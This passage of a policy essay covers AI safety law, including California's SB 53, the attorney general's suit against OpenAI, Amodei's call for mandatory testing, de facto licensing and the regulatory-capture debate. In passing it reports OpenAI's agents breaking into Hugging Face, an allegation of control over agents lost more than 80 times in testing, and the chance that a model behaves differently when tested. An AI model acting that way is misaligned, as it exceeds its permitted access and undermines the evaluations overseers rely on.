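Anthropic supported the bill, while industry groups opposed it. OpenAI instead proposed, in a letter to Newsom titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have spared OpenAI some duplicate work, but also let a company meet California's requirements without accepting any new duty there.

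Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes OpenAI and Meta as softly supporting the law afterwards but warning against a patchwork of state laws. Companies risk little by softly supporting a law that has already passed, so Anthropic's earlier endorsement is stronger evidence of its views.

### How SB 53 makes a company's promise enforceable

SB 53 does not tell a developer which capabilities are too dangerous. It turns the developer's own safety framework into a legal standard:

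1. The law covers large frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.
2. Each must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains.
3. If a developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
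4. If it breaks the framework, the attorney general can sue. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

Suppose a developer's framework promises an outside test for biological risks before each major release, and the developer skips one to meet a deadline. Before 2026, the developer would have faced criticism. Now the attorney general can take it to court, even though the legislature never decided that such tests were necessary.

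This approach partly answers the complaint that legislators do not know where to set limits. Companies set the limits and can revise them quickly, while the state holds companies to them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law mainly as a way to generate evidence for better policies later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

The drawback is that a company now takes a legal risk with every precise promise it makes. A cautious lawyer would recommend "We will apply appropriate safeguards" over "We will not release a model that passes this test," because the vaguer promise is harder to enforce.

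Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's SB 53, but says its Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy". The commitments to delay in that policy are therefore probably not enforceable in California unless the compliance framework repeats them. SB 53 also penalises some false or misleading statements about risk, but dropping a voluntary promise that was made honestly does not count as making a false statement.

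The state also has few ways to discover a breach. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed which employees the law protects. The strongest protections go to staff whose job is to handle serious safety risks. An engineer on another team who notices a broken promise has less protection, and a contractor has none under this law.

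The penalty under SB 53 is also small, at most $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million. If a company would lose $50 million by delaying a release for a month, a single $1 million penalty would not deter it, even if the state were certain to catch the violation. A lawsuit can still hurt the company in other ways, by forcing it to hand over documents or by worrying customers and investors.

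### The first tests in California

Within six weeks, the AI watchdog The Midas Project made the first public allegation of a breach, saying that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". In September the group accused OpenAI of failing to publish promised risk assessments for newer models, including assessments of loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

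California does not appear to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 yet. Both allegations came from people outside the government who compared published documents, which is one of the ways ARI expected enforcement to begin.

A more serious gap appeared in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to Pho, the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. In the final text, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack hurt nobody physically, so the amendment that limited some incidents to those causing harm is probably why it did not have to be reported.

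Members of Congress have since drafted a broader definition. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control of such model" as an incident without requiring an injury (US House of Representatives, 2026).

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Both Constantin and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*) link the request to a hack. In September OpenAI backed four California bills, two of which would set up independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. California passed a law on audit standards that month.

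Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November despite the request. He had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company in late September (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he also accuses the company of obstructing his investigations.

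The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while failing "to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

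The case points to another way a voluntary commitment can gain legal force. If a company publicly claims to take a precaution but doesn't, the claim may be an unfair or deceptive business practice, even if no AI law exists. Bonta wants an injunction, which could matter more than a fine because a judge could use it to order changes in how OpenAI tests models. But this route covers only public promises, so a developer that says nothing about its safeguards is harder to sue for misleading people.

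### Amodei's move from transparency to mandatory testing

Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it required little. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks from AI would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He argues that developers should therefore disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, which would give legislators evidence for writing narrower rules later. For this reason, Anthropic helped pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

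By June, he thought the evidence had arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities showed that AI models had become tools of "global and national strategic consequence". He expected biological risks to follow soon, and serious risks from autonomous models perhaps not long after.

He now wants regulation modelled on agencies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration. Tests and audits would be mandatory, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed them. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay. Quartz (2026) reports that it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Independent testers would look for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control,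 and AI that speeds up AI development.

The comparison with aircraft supports mandatory testing better than it supports any particular test. Engineers have spent decades studying how wings and engines fail. An AI model, unlike an aircraft, might also behave differently because it is being tested. The regulator would therefore need the power to demand new kinds of test as well as enforce the old ones.

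The essay also proposes laws on the uses at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement, place such weapons under the authority of courts and senior human overseers, and stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk for analysis. Unlike Anthropic's contract terms, these laws would bind every supplier. But the weapons ban is narrower than the company's own limit, because Amodei accepts that democracies may need autonomous weapons against foreign enemies.

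OpenAI had published its own federal framework eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the main difference from Anthropic's is that OpenAI's evaluator "cannot block deployment". If testers found that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, OpenAI's version would have them report it, while Anthropic's would let the government stop the release. OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's position, at least in tone. It now writes that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress" and wants mandatory national rules.

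Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December. Proposals included the FRONTIER Act and a draft of the Great American AI Act, which members of both parties released in June. According to *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026), the draft would require outside audits, protect whistleblowers and allow civil penalties, but would also override certain state AI laws. That combination appeals to companies that dislike following different rules in each state, but it conflicts with Amodei's wish for a federal minimum.

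Republican leaders are unenthusiastic about binding law. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies, not Congress, were responsible for making AI safe. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that David Sacks, the White House adviser, told Amodei to go ahead and slow down without waiting for permission. Amodei's November essay set out five principles for a law, and Terry (2026) describes its reception outside Anthropic as "chilly" in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

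### Licensing in practice

Congress has not acted, but the US government has already stopped a release. A June executive order set up a voluntary programme in which the National Security Agency tests frontier models for offensive cyber capabilities before release. Companies can give the government access up to 30 days early, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

On 12 June, two days after Anthropic published its proposal, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5. LawAI explains that this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether, because a service with users around the world cannot easily check each one's nationality. The government allowed the model back on 1 July, and OpenAI later limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

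Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice. Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it can sell something. No US law requires this for AI models, but a company that has seen a rival lose its best product for more than two weeks has good reason to show its next model to officials and wait for their approval.

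This may be the most powerful check on American developers today, but it lacks much of what makes a binding rule useful. A statute would specify which abilities are unacceptable, how the government will test for them, and how companies can appeal. Without one, developers have to guess. Officials can also be lenient with companies they like and harsh with those they don't, and Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon at the time. A company might well prefer a strict statute for these reasons, which are selfish but respectable.

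### Who supports binding rules, and who resists them

Leading developers that keep their model weights private have become the main corporate supporters of binding rules, many of which place little burden on them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had become law. A company that already publishes a safety framework and tests its models loses little when a law requires both, and it gains some assurance that its rivals will have to do the same.

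Binding rules pose a greater risk to developers that publish their models' weights. These developers cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, or monitor how those people use it, so a duty to shut models down or prevent misuse could make open release impossible. Meta, which at the time released the weights of its best models, made this argument against SB 1047. Mistral was in a similar position when it complained about the EU's rules. Some people want such rules for the same reason, since dangerous open models are the hardest to recall.

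Chip makers sell to competing AI developers and would lose sales if the AI race slowed. Nvidia has opposed proposed limits on its exports, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. But he was willing to sign the White House Accord, which does not restrict chip sales.

Investors have put the most money into opposing binding law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that state AI laws could violate the US Constitution by burdening commerce between states. It also helped found Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light, uniform federal rules. The fund said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Meta set up its own political funds, including one in California with $20 million.

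Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In his June essay, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the essay's legislative proposals.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the main funders of the super PAC Leading the Future. He gave the money personally, and OpenAI has since asked for stricter laws, so it would be wrong to treat his donations as company policy. But legislators might reasonably worry that the super PAC would oppose them at the next election if they supported the regulation OpenAI asks for.

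Employees have tended to be more supportive of binding law than their companies. In September 2024 more than a hundred current and former staff of leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, publicly urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, which all three companies or their parent companies opposed. The signatories were a small, self-selected minority of the workforce. They also had less to lose from the bill than their employers did, except through the value of their shares.

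### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

Sacks has repeatedly accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. In October he wrote that a "new Anthropic-written safety bill" was circulating in Congress and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he also has an interest in the outcome, but that does not make him wrong.

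If the charge is right, Anthropic should support rules that burden smaller rivals more than itself and oppose rules that would hurt it most. Established companies should generally want regulation, while newcomers resist it. The rules that pass should closely resemble what the leading companies already do.

The last prediction fits best, as CSIS found. Legislators also cut SB 53's penalties and narrowed its incident reporting, changes that industry benefited from and may have secured. People move between the companies and the institutions that study how to govern them. Of those who worked on or advised Ziosi's report about implementing SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works for the California office that receives the incident reports. Such moves can lead a regulator to adopt the industry's view of the world even if no one behaves corruptly.

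The claim about start-ups is weaker, because Anthropic's June proposal applied only to companies with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. A typical start-up would be exempt however much computing power it used. Sacks also asks whether 10²⁵ operations is still the frontier. The EU has used that number since 2024, so it did not originate with Anthropic. His criticism would be stronger if the October bill had dropped or lowered the revenue and spending thresholds.

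Medium-sized challengers have a better complaint, because a fixed compliance cost would take a larger share of their revenue. If testing and auditing cost each covered company $10 million a year, a company earning $50 billion would spend 0.02 percent of its revenue on them, while one that had just reached $500 million would spend 2 percent. Congress could reduce the difference by charging fees in proportion to revenue and using them to pay for the tests.

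The companies' record on specific bills does not fit well with the charge that large AI companies support regulation to burden smaller rivals. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047 in 2024, though they could have afforded to comply far more easily than their smaller rivals. OpenAI's change of position in 2026 is ambiguous evidence. The company may have learned from the attack on Hugging Face, or it may have decided that if it had to pay for better security, its competitors should too.

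Anthropic's support for a government veto is harder to explain as self-interest. Within two days of publishing its proposal, it lost its best public model to a government order. Five months later, Amodei was still asking for government power to stop risky work, and now wanted it to cover training as well as releases. A company seeking protection from competition would not usually ask for a power that officials had just used against it. Anthropic may have expected a statute to be fairer than an export order, but a statutory veto could still harm it badly.

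Sacks prefers product liability to government approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe is about to try something similar, with strict liability rules that start on 9 December. Under these rules, an injured person will not have to prove that the maker of defective software was careless. Courts and victims enforce the rules, which avoids the problem of a regulator that the industry controls.

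Safety advocates reply that liability laws apply only after the damage is done, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). This is a serious weakness if the damage could exceed everything the company owns. The European rules would also have done little for Hugging Face, because they compensate people rather than companies and don't cover experimental models that aren't on the market. Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Liability will seem much more adequate to anyone who agrees with him about the size of the danger.

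The risk of regulatory capture is a stronger reason to keep AI companies from writing the rules than to have no rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Representative Ro Khanna similarly welcomed the Accord's independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency, not to the company's leaders. Either change would make a law harder to capture, whereas leaving safety to the companies would give them the control that critics of capture fear.
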